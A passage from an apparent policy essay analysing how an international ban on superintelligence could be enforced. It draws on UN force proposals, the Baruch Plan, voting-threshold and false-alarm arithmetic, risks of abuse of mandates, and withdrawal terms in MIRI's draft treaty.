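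Even if the five powers had agreed to create a force, it could not have coerced any of them, because each could veto its use. According to Van Slyck's *Peace* (1963), a guide for citizens' discussion groups, by the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France wanted to carry out Article 43 as written, while the United States and Britain resisted because a single veto could keep the UN from acting. A ban on superintelligence enforced this way would exempt the United States and China, the countries most able to break it.

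Smaller proposals fared little better. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the first UN secretary-general, asked for a guard of up to 5,000 to supervise truces and plebiscites. After the Soviet Union objected strongly and the Western powers had doubts, he cut the number to 800. Interest revived after the Cold War, but in 1994 the Clinton administration announced that it "does not support a standing U.N. army", according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?*.

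Without a standing force, an international authority has to ask governments for troops each time, and they often refuse. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council decided to enlarge its mission there. Nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby, but Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that none of them would contribute. In the early 1960s, several governments tried to change the UN's policy in the Congo by withdrawing their troops or threatening to. An authority that had to borrow its aircraft could face the same problem when it discovered a banned training run.

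### Clark and Sohn's peace force

The most detailed plan for a standing force appeared in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn. They proposed rewriting the UN Charter so that every country would disband its armed forces over ten years, keeping only lightly armed police. A UN Peace Force would become the only army in the world.

Accounts of the force's size differ. Van Slyck gives 200,000 to 300,000 full-time soldiers, with a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. Other summaries put the upper limit for full-time soldiers at 600,000. In 1962 Clark and Sohn recast the plan as a draft treaty, with 200,000 to 400,000 full-time soldiers and a reserve of 300,000 to 600,000.

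All the soldiers would be individual volunteers, so no government could recall them. Clark and Sohn also limited how many could come from any one country and kept their bases out of the largest states. Five officers from smaller countries would command the force under an executive council in which no member had a veto. The council would answer to a General Assembly with seats based partly on population.

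Clark and Sohn let the UN keep nuclear weapons, but a separate UN nuclear authority would hold them instead of its soldiers. The General Assembly could release them only if a state had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. Sohn had explained why the UN needed them in a lecture three years before the book. Inspectors could control future production, he said, but a great power might keep bombs it had made before inspections began, because inspectors couldn't check what had already been produced. He wanted the UN to have enough atomic weapons to offset any hidden ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955).

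The same difficulty would arise under a ban on AI. Inspectors might account for every chip from the day the treaty took effect and still not know whether a government had kept a copy of a powerful model made before then. But a copy held by the UN would not offset a hidden one the way Sohn expected the UN's bombs to offset hidden ones. To use its copy, the authority would have to run a dangerous system, which might cause the accident that the ban was meant to prevent.

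For a short time, governments took proposals like these seriously. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general disarmament, known as the McCloy–Zorin agreement after the two negotiators. The principles included a UN peace force and inspections that no state could veto. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, a sympathetic account, the world federalist Baratta argues that the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War made people forget the agreement.

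But the two governments had never agreed on who would control the force. The American draft treaty of 1962 would have strengthened the force until no nation could defy it, and no country could have vetoed its use. The Soviet draft kept it under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Americans also wanted the force to have nuclear weapons. In *Atoms for Police*, Musto (2020) sees that idea as a sign of how hard it was for the United States to pursue disarmament while clinging to its own arsenal.

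Lopez-Claros and colleagues have revived the plan with a larger force that would have no nuclear weapons. It would have between 600,000 and 1.2 million full-time soldiers. They estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person on Earth, compared with the $234 per person that governments were spending on their armed forces. States would disarm while the UN built up the force.

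One of their rules would suit an AI ban well. If a state runs a prohibited installation, the force should occupy it, and destroy it only if nothing else would stop the illegal work. Troops who occupied a data centre could preserve logs that an air strike would destroy, so a review could establish whether the accusation was true. But they would have to seize the site and hold it, which takes far more military strength than a raid.

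### What the force would threaten

Thomas Schelling doubted that disarmament would end deterrence. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (Foreign Affairs, 1962), he pointed out that a disarmed country would still have its engineers, factories and knowledge of how to make bombs. In a crisis, each side might hurry to rearm for fear that the other would finish first. He thought disarmament would be stable only if a head start in rearming brought little advantage. A ban on superintelligence does poorly on this test, because those who want to build it often expect a head start to be decisive.

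An international force meant to stop such a race would need a way to threaten violators. It could threaten to defeat and occupy the violator, wreck the forbidden project, or inflict so much pain that the government gave in.

A threat to occupy a large country is hard to believe. Military planners sometimes use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that is 6.8 million soldiers, more than five times the largest standing force that Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose. Even if the rule overstates the number needed by a factor of three, that force would be too small.

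Wrecking the project takes much less force. A few squadrons of aircraft could ruin a data centre if the violator's air defences were weak and the inspectors had found the site in time. This is deterrence by denial, but as with any such attack, copies of the model's weights could survive elsewhere.

Threatening punishment would require the fewest weapons, and nuclear weapons would make the punishment terrible, but a violator might not believe the threat. A country that has lost a city may well retaliate in anger, whereas an international staff would have to decide calmly to kill a country's civilians because its government had trained an AI model, perhaps before the model had hurt anyone. Some of the officers would have relatives in the target country. A government that expected the officers to refuse the order would keep building the banned AI.

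In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling warned against expecting an ideal strategy for such a force, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding one for themselves. He also left open how the force would be commanded. He joked that a distrustful political authority might copy the Roman senate during Hannibal's invasion and appoint generals who ruled on alternate days.

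He also saw that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. An international force would have a worse version of this problem. To be ready for a violation by the United States or China, its staff would have to write plans for attacking both countries, while both governments were paying for the force and had citizens working in its headquarters. Without such plans, the force would have to improvise against the countries best able to resist it.

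### Niebuhr, Claude and Bull

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the whole approach in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He thought people obeyed a government mainly because they already belonged to a community, which police could help hold together but could not create. By this argument, people would obey a world army only once the world had become united enough to have little need of it.

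The League of Nations sent its one international force to the Saar, a territory between France and Germany, in December 1934. About 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers went there to keep order during a vote on the territory's future. Lopez-Claros and colleagues call the force remarkably successful, and the soldiers never had to use their weapons. But France and Germany had both accepted the vote, so the soldiers did not have to impose anything on a great power. Their success shows how useful neutral troops can be once the main parties have agreed, which is roughly what Niebuhr would have expected.

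Inis Claude, an American political scientist, questioned the comparison with a police force. In *Power and International Relations* (1962), he argued that governments usually keep powerful groups in order by bargaining with them, not by outgunning them, and that failed bargaining can lead to civil war. The American federal government did force eleven southern states back into the Union in the 1860s, but hundreds of thousands of people died in the war.

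Clark and Sohn proposed enforcing the law on individuals. Regional UN courts would try people who broke the disarmament rules, and Baratta adds that even heads of government could stand trial. For an AI ban, this would mean arresting the head of a company instead of bombing the country where it operates. That approach suits companies that break the law against their government's wishes, but it does little about a government that runs the project itself and refuses to hand anyone over.

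Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, was more worried that a world authority might succeed. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977) he repeated an old objection to world government, that people it oppressed would have no foreign country to flee to. An enforcing body for AI would have a much narrower purpose, and its supporters could fairly say that states would keep their own laws, taxes and police. But aircraft that can destroy a data centre can also destroy a parliament, so the limits on the body's purpose would protect people only if someone could stop the body from ignoring those limits.

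Lopez-Claros and colleagues reply that worries about a stronger UN "largely miss the point", since governments can design checks against misuse and the present system already leads to many deaths. They are right about the present system, and Rwanda is a horrific example. But they also describe peace operations as mainly a technical matter, and a decision to attack a great power hardly seems technical.

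### How strong the force would have to be

A standing force has to be strong enough to defeat any state that breaks the ban, but weak enough for the other states to defeat it if it is captured. A simple model shows when both are possible.

Let the strength of all the world's national forces add up to 100, and let S be the strength of the strongest state. The international force has strength F, on top of the 100. It can defeat any single state if F is greater than S. Now suppose that the strongest state captures it, by bribing its commanders or seizing its bases. Together they have F + S, while all the other states have 100 − S. The others can still win if F + S is less than 100 − S, which means that F must be less than 100 − 2S. So F has to satisfy

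S < F < 100 − 2S

F can do this only if S is less than 100 − 2S, which means S must be less than a third of 100. If the strongest state has a third or more of all state power, any force able to defeat that state would be too dangerous if the state took control of it.

| Strengths of six states | F must be above | F must be below | Is there a suitable F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
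| 45, 25, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 45 | 10 | No |
| 4.5, 2.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 (every state in the row above disarms by 90%) | 4.5 | 1 | No |
| 25, 25, 10, 10, 5, 5 (only the state with 45 disarms, to 25) | 25 | 30 | Yes |

In the top row, a force of 35 could defeat the strongest state. If that state captured the force, their combined strength would be 65, against 70 for everyone else. The others would have only a narrow advantage, and they would all have to fight.

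Equal percentage cuts, like the tenth a year in Clark and Sohn's plan, reduce the size of the force that the world needs but leave the strongest state with the same share of national military strength. A safe force would therefore be possible only if the strongest state disarmed faster than the others, which it would be unlikely to accept. Once every national army has gone, nobody can defeat the force. Clark and Sohn accepted this and relied on rules about recruitment, bases and command to prevent misuse of the force.

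There is no agreed measure of military strength, but spending gives a rough idea. The United States accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If spending measured strength, F would have to be both above 37 and below 26, so no suitable force could exist. Soldiers and weapons cost less in China and Russia than in America, so the true American share may be under a third. The revived Clark–Sohn force would in any case be far too small until states had disarmed, since its budget of $150 billion a year is less than a quarter of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2018.

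Enforcing a ban on AI might not require a force that could win a war. If a force with a third of a state's strength could break through and destroy that state's large data centres, F would only have to exceed S/3, and a suitable F would exist as long as the strongest state had less than about 43% of the total. If that state had 40, F could be between 13.3 and 20. This is the best case for a small, specialised force, but it assumes that the violator would accept the loss of its data centres and not go on to attack the force's bases.

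The force could also rely on allies. In the world where the strongest state has 45, a force of 8 would be safe, because even if the strongest state captured it, that state would have only 53 against the others' 55. To defeat the strongest state, the force would need more than 37 from its allies. These would have to include the state with 25, because the other four have only 30 between them. So nobody could coerce the strongest state, with or without a UN force, unless the second strongest agreed to fight. If the two resemble the United States and China, this is close to MIRI's council of two.

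The model also leaves out collusion. In the top row, the two strongest states have 55 of the 100 between them, so they could defeat the others without capturing the force. There would have to be at least six equal powers for a force to be able to defeat any one of them without letting any two that captured it defeat the rest. Four would be enough if only one state might capture it.

### Nuclear-armed violators

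All this arithmetic holds only if the stronger side wins and the weaker side can't hurt it unbearably before losing. That isn't the case if the weaker side has a small nuclear arsenal and some of the weapons would survive an attack.

Suppose a violator has 20 nuclear missiles hidden on lorries and submarines, and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20. With 100 missiles, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1%. Each missile that survives could destroy a city. Even if the international force had ten times the violator's tanks and aircraft, its members would still have to decide whether closing a data centre was worth the risk of losing Paris or Shanghai.

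Nuclear weapons would also make a captured force more dangerous. If the authority had its own stock, as Clark and Sohn wanted, anyone who seized the authority could threaten the cities of states that tried to retake it. Those states would no longer be safe just because they had more conventional forces. A force without nuclear weapons would be safer but less able to act against a nuclear power. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want their force to be capable of destroying nuclear weapons without having any. It might be able to destroy a few bombs that a disarmed state had hidden, but it could hardly destroy a fleet of missile submarines.

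An international force has an unusual advantage in a nuclear crisis because it has no cities of its own to lose. But its bases would be in other countries, and a state violating the ban could threaten those countries. The host governments would then have strong reasons to order the force's aircraft to stay on the ground.

The authority would have to deal with this problem from the start, because nine states have nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. Much of the threat of force behind any ban would have to work against states that can destroy their attackers.

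Nuclear weapons haven't protected their owners from every attack. In May 2025 India struck air bases in Pakistan, and in June Ukrainian drones damaged Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with a nuclear strike. Each seems to have judged that the damage, though serious, didn't threaten its survival. An enforcing body could try to stay below the same threshold by attacking only the data centre, saying so at once, and leaving the government and its nuclear forces alone.

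The comparison has limits. India has nuclear weapons too and could retaliate against further escalation, and Ukraine was already fighting for its existence, so it had little left to fear from escalation. A government that thought superintelligence was its only protection against its rivals might also see the loss of a data centre as a threat to its survival.

Whether the enforcing body would risk a strike depends on what its members believe about AI. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the members regard such a war as a quarter as bad as human extinction. The strike is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. A member that thought the training run had a 10% chance of killing everyone would support a strike if it expected the strike to remove most of that danger. A member that put the chance at 0.1% would consider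 the strike reckless. The violator would know this and focus its diplomacy on the sceptical members during the crisis.

Sanctions, a chip embargo and covert sabotage carry less risk of war, so threats to use them are easier to believe. They would work best against a state like Pakistan or North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but can't make advanced chips, and less well against China or the United States.

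For any threat beyond these, the authority would depend on other nuclear powers. If the United States broke the ban, its government would pay much more attention to what China and Russia were prepared to do than to the views of a UN general with a few hundred aircraft.

A small international force could still be useful if it were in place before the violation. Guards stationed at monitored data centres could not hold off an army, but they might need only minutes to wreck the chips when soldiers arrived to seize them. The government would then have to replace the chips before it could train anything. Nobody would have to bomb a nuclear power to do this, but the nuclear power would have to let foreign guards in while it was still complying, and trust that nobody would bribe or trick them into wrecking a lawful data centre.

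## Who orders an attack, and how the order could be abused or blocked

A trigger rule can fail by letting the enforcing body attack an innocent state or by stopping it from attacking a guilty one. Making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. If any single member can order an attack, a violator's allies can't block it, but one hostile member can order an attack on a law-abiding state. Requiring every member to agree keeps innocent states fairly safe, but it also lets a single member protect an ally that has violated the ban.

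### The Baruch Plan

Governments first argued over such a rule in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, finished a plan drafted by a panel led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread the plants across several countries, so a government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize those on its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent".

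The plan left open who would respond to the signal. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the panel expected a war but thought technical advisers should not decide how to start one. The panel estimated that a government would need about a year after seizing the plants to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. One member imagined the ruler of Ruritania sending soldiers to throw out the authority's staff. Other countries would ask what had happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer and declare war, and their aircraft would bomb the stolen plant first.

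President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch complained that the plan would only give warning of violations. Lilienthal agreed but said that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months and that better technology would shorten it further. He persuaded Truman to add punishment for violators and to rule out any veto of the punishment, although General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that penalties would work.

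In June Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". That punishment could have included atomic attack, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on it (*The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb).

American diplomats later listed the offences they had in mind, including possessing a bomb, seizing a plant, obstructing the authority's work and running a dangerous project without a licence. They also suggested that the treaty could widen the meaning of "armed attack", the condition for self-defence in the UN Charter, to cover some steps leading up to an atomic attack. MIRI's draft treaty on AI relies on a similarly broad idea of self-defence.

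The United States had itself insisted on a veto when governments wrote the Charter a year earlier, because it would not let anyone order American troops into action without its consent. Baruch said his exception covered only atomic energy. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to weaken the veto on any question of peace and security. He proposed that the United States destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Under his plan, each country would punish violations under its own laws, so a government that broke the treaty would have been responsible for punishing itself.

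But the Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority voting. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Under the rule Baruch proposed, a similar majority could have ordered an attack on the Soviet Union. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The dispute over the veto probably mattered less to the Baruch Plan's failure than it seemed to at the time. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto made no practical difference, since a serious violation would end cooperation within the UN anyway. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued publicly that if one country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the council. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several other causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. It required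 the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until much later. Stalin had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

The dispute over the veto gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to say no, because it could defend the Charter instead of explaining why it didn't want foreign inspectors. In 1947 it proposed letting the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans did not ask which cases, which Wu regards as a missed opportunity.

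Wallace was right that no veto would have stopped a war between great powers, but his argument doesn't cover a country that others have wrongly accused. If any signatory can go to war on its own judgement, nobody can block a mistaken attack. MIRI's Article XII has the same gap, because the council reviews an attack only after it has begun.

### What the veto protects

The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to order sanctions or force, and any of the five permanent members can veto the order. A member involved in a dispute must abstain when the council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of building banned AI could veto its own punishment.

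Permanent members also use their vetoes to protect allies. By the end of October 2026, Russia and the Soviet Union had cast 164 vetoes, 18 of them to protect Syria, and the United States had cast 95, 51 of them to protect Israel. Some vetoes stop investigations. In 2017 Russia ended the work of a team that had just blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack, and in 2024 it shut down the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

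The usual defence of the veto is that it keeps the UN from declaring war on a nuclear power. If the council could outvote China and order the bombing of Chinese data centres, governments would either ignore the order or carry it out and risk a world war. This is a good reason to let permanent members veto attacks on themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them protect other countries, such as Syria.

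The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If one of the other parties complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, though Russia and China called the move invalid.

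If a government turned inspectors away, an AI treaty could start a chip embargo unless the UN Security Council passed a resolution to prevent it. Using the same procedure for air strikes would be reckless, because any permanent member could turn an accusation into an attack by vetoing the resolution.

### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Before anyone votes, inspectors have to decide which sites look suspicious. Suppose they examine 1,000 sites, 20 of which hide banned projects. Their test, perhaps a comparison of electricity use with declared work, catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It therefore flags 18 sites that hide banned projects and 49 that don't, so only 27% of the flagged sites are in violation.

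There are so many innocent sites that a test that wrongly flags only one in twenty of them still produces more false alarms than real discoveries. People often find this surprising because such a test sounds reliable. The problem gets worse if the ban works well. With only two guilty sites among the 1,000, the same test would flag about 52, and a flagged site would have a 3.5% chance of being guilty.

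Attacking every flagged site in the first example would mean bombing 49 innocent sites to stop 18 guilty ones. A government would accept this if it thought missing a violation was at least 2.7 times as bad as bombing an innocent site, and sincere supporters of the ban would put the ratio far higher.

A second test would help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 16 of the 18 guilty sites and two or three of the 49 innocent ones, so a site that both tests flagged would have an 87% chance of being guilty. But the second test would take time, and it would miss two more of the guilty sites.

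The obvious second test is to ask to visit. A government might refuse because it was guilty, or because it didn't want foreigners near its commercial and military secrets. If 90% of the guilty governments refused and 20% of the innocent ones did, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt from 27% to 62%. That might justify an embargo, but nearly four in ten of the governments that refused would still be innocent.

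### How many votes to require

In this example, each of a council's ten members looks at the evidence and votes for or against an attack. A member votes to attack with probability 0.8 if the accused state is guilty and 0.1 if it is innocent. For now, we assume the members decide independently. The last two columns show what happens if someone has bought two of the votes.

| Votes needed | Innocent state attacked | Guilty state attacked | Innocent state attacked, two votes bought in favour | Guilty state attacked, two votes bought against |
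|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | over 99.9% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 97% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 8 | under 0.0001% | 68% | 0.002% | 17% |
| 10 | almost never | 11% | almost never | 0% |

Requiring six votes works well here, because the council would almost never attack an innocent state and would miss only 3% of the guilty ones. If it voted on all 67 flagged sites from the earlier example, it would probably attack 17 of the 18 guilty sites and none of the innocent ones. If only three votes were required, it would also catch the last guilty site, but it would bomb three or four innocent ones. If the vote had to be unanimous, it would attack about two of the 18 guilty sites.

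Bribery does the most damage when ordering an attack takes either very few votes or all of them. If three of ten votes are enough, someone who has bought two needs only one honest member to vote for an unjustified attack by mistake, and at least one of the eight does so 57% of the time. If the vote must be unanimous, a violator can block an attack by buying a single member. Requiring six votes protects better against both kinds of bribery, although a violator with two allies on the council would still escape one time in five.

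The Security Council's rule would often fail to authorize action even if nobody had bought a vote. With fifteen members, the same chances and no permanent member with a stake in the outcome, all five permanent members would support action only 33% of the time. An unconvinced member might abstain instead of voting no, which would let action pass more often.

### Ten votes and one report

Real governments share intelligence, so they don't decide independently. A convincing false report, whether an insider planted it or someone made a mistake, could mislead all of them at once.

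Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a report makes an innocent state look guilty, and that each member then has an 80% chance of voting to attack. Suppose also that members are slightly more careful than before the rest of the time, so each one's overall chance of voting to attack an innocent state is still 10%. The chance of a wrongful attack under the six-vote rule rises from 0.015% to 4.8%, more than 300 times as high. Requiring eight votes lowers it only to 3.4%, because the extra voters have read the same report.

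Alliances have a similar effect. If a great power's government and four of the other nine members always vote together, they need only one more vote to order an attack. The chance of attacking an innocent state is then 4.1%, and no attack can go ahead unless the great power wants it. The Soviet Union feared this kind of majority in 1946.

A treaty could require votes from rival blocs, so that no alliance could order an attack alone. This would make bribery and bias less dangerous, but it would also give each bloc a veto. It would do little about a false report that both blocs believed, and only independent evidence can help with that.

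The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much independent evidence can matter, and that a trigger rule can stop only those who can't attack without permission. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball had told German intelligence about mobile factories for germ weapons. The United States repeated his claims to the UN Security Council in February, and he later admitted he had made them up. UN inspectors had meanwhile returned to Iraq, and in March they told the council they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain couldn't gather nine votes and faced a French veto, so they withdrew their resolution and invaded with their own armies.

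### Misuse by lawful commanders

When Britain and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, they argued that the Security Council had already authorised them to use force. In November 1990 the Council had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area, without setting an expiry date. The two governments said that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived this authority. Most international lawyers rejected the argument, but an end date in the original resolution would have made it much harder to make.

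Libya was a clearer case of a limited purpose that grew. In March 2011 the council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians from Gaddafi's forces, and ruled out a foreign occupation. NATO kept bombing until October, when rebels killed Gaddafi. A British parliamentary committee later concluded that the mission had drifted into regime change. Defenders could answer that civilians would not have been safe while he ruled. Russia, which had abstained in the vote, cited Libya when it vetoed resolutions on Syria. Misusing one mandate can therefore protect later offenders by making governments unwilling to grant another.

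An AI treaty would create another opportunity for abuse, because somebody has to keep updating the definition of banned AI. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, the council would have to lower the ceiling for training runs from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 within two years just to keep the same abilities out of reach. Because even an honest council would have to make such changes quickly, outsiders would struggle to tell if a dishonest one had lowered the ceiling to stop a lawful run that a competitor started that week. Advance notice would help, as would a rule that nobody may attack a run that inspectors have already approved, unless it departs from what they approved or new evidence shows that it is dangerous.

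Emergency powers also tend to last. Syria declared a state of emergency in 1963 and lifted it in 2011. A few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised force against those responsible. That law was still in effect more than twenty years later, and presidents had used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia.

Scher and colleagues propose a ban that might last for decades, until researchers have succeeded for years in keeping AI under control. They add that leaders may also want to wait until the world has dealt with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. These are reasonable worries about AI, but they are poor conditions for ending a council's power to order attacks, because a council that could keep its powers until unemployment was solved might never have to give them up.

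### Whether the enforcing body could become a despotism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-maker strong enough to prevent any challenge to its rule. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers the possibility that a future invention will let small groups destroy civilisation unless governments can watch nearly everyone and act together across borders. He accepts that a tyrant could also use such powers. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make a similar case for narrower policing.

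In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worried more about world government than about the dangers it might be set up to prevent. He argued that the Soviet and Chinese dictatorships softened partly because new leaders lacked their predecessors' zeal, and partly because people could see that other countries were richer and freer. People under a totalitarian world government would have no other countries to compare with their own, and better surveillance might help the government keep doubters out of power. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He had little evidence for that figure, but his reasoning about foreign rivals is plausible.

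An enforcing body for AI would have far narrower powers than a world government. The more likely danger is that the United States and China, which control the council in MIRI's draft, would agree to use the enforcing body against everyone else. Two governments acting together could fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton if nobody could resist them.

Scher and colleagues think a race is the greater danger, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. The enforcing body's commanders would depend on thousands of soldiers, inspectors and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist, whereas a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might need none of them. MIRI's comparison is persuasive if such systems are possible and would obey. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, because that person sees a new coercive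 power and little danger for it to prevent.

The comparison also depends on how long the ban lasts. If the enforcing body had a 0.2% chance each year of turning into a lasting despotism, the cumulative risk would reach 10% after about 53 years, or after more than two centuries if the chance were 0.05%. Nobody knows the real figure. It would probably rise if ordinary computers became able to train dangerous systems, because inspectors would then have to watch homes as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues think watching homes would be wrong even if it were possible.

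### Limiting the order

To prevent abuse, they suggest that several countries share control, that laws define the new powers narrowly, and that governments be open about using them. These suggestions are brief, and the details would matter a great deal.

A narrow mandate is easier to write for AI than it was for Libya. A commander can pursue a mandate to "protect civilians" in almost any way, but an order to destroy the chips at one address, and the cooling plant that serves them, is complete once both are destroyed. The order could forbid attacks on political leaders and on anything it doesn't name. If the violator moved the chips, the commander would need a new order, and the delay might let the violator get them out of reach. That is a real drawback, but letting the commander choose the next target would be worse.

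Courts have been better at condemning force than at stopping it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. A court could do more if it ruled before the attack and the aircraft belonged to a body that accepted its rulings.

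Such a court would need to hear both sides. The secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials say they amended or withdrew many weak requests before the court ruled, but in those years the judges normally heard only from the government. A court for AI strikes could appoint a lawyer to argue for the accused state and give that lawyer the inspectors' raw data. The court would have time for a week's hearing if training was slow, but if training took only a few weeks, the judges might have to rule within a day or two on evidence they had hardly read.

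An expiry date determines whether a veto can prolong a measure or end it. The UN Security Council imposed trade sanctions on Iraq in 1990 with no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States could veto. With an end date, the sanctions would have lapsed unless the council had voted to renew them. Authority to attack should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after 30 days. But the mandate for AI inspections should have no end date, because a violator's ally would veto its renewal, as Russia did to shut down the investigation in Syria and the panel on North Korea.

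The last safeguard is to keep the people who judge the evidence separate from the people who plan attacks. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and he expects states to do most of the enforcing. IAEA inspectors report to a board of governments and command no forces, so they have less reason to exaggerate a threat than a general who wants a bigger budget, and governments have less reason to fear letting them in. The UN inspectors in Iraq lost much of governments' trust when American intelligence used their work for spying.

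Separation also allows the treaty to require both that inspectors certify the violation and that the council vote to act. In the example of the false report, the six-vote rule led to an attack on an innocent state 4.8% of the time. That would fall to about 0.24% if inspectors who hadn't relied on the report also had to visit the site, and they wrongly condemned one innocent site in twenty. But a guilty government could stop the attack by keeping the inspectors out. The treaty would need another way to act when that happened, such as a vote of eight members instead of six. Judging by the table, about a third of guilty states would then escape.

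## Keeping member states, bases and troops from defecting

The enforcing body cannot carry out an attack if it has lost its aircraft, airfield or crews. A member state can leave the treaty, and a contributor can call its soldiers home. A host government can seize a base and the weapons on it. A unit can obey its own officers or its soldiers' home government instead of the body that pays it. A safeguard against one kind of defection can make another worse. For example, mixing nationalities on each ship makes it hard for one government to take over a crew, but it also means that every ship loses sailors when a government recalls its own.

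### Leaving the treaty

Article XV of MIRI's draft lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is common wording in arms control. The member must give 12 months' notice and spend that year proving it will be unable to build banned AI after it leaves. It must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it can still be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond those they found in earlier treaties.

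Members that stay can keep using their chips under supervision, so almost any government with chips would lose by leaving honestly. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have even less reason to give notice. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s finished a dangerous training run in 230 days. A government with that many chips that expelled the inspectors and started at once would finish 135 days before a year's notice ran out.

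States have treated notice periods differently. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Naval Treaty required. It designed the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit, during that period, but waited until the treaty expired to start building it. North Korea gave three months' notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably behave more like North Korea, because each month of waiting would give others time to stop it.

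Article XV could still give the other members an early warning, since a government that meant to keep its chips would have to stop shipping them abroad. But the draft does not list a breach of Article XV among those that justify force, so to use force the other members would have to rely on the rule against unmonitored chips and show that the chips were meant for superintelligence. A stricter clause could require a departing state to switch off its large clusters on the day it gave notice and surrender them in monthly instalments, so that a missed instalment would reveal bad faith within weeks.

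Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume their own work in time to stay ahead. MIRI's notice period is instead meant to give the remaining members time to disarm the one that is leaving. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could build advanced AI, but he warns that governments are more likely to break a treaty that preserves too little of their sovereignty. MIRI's exit terms are burdensome enough to carry this risk.

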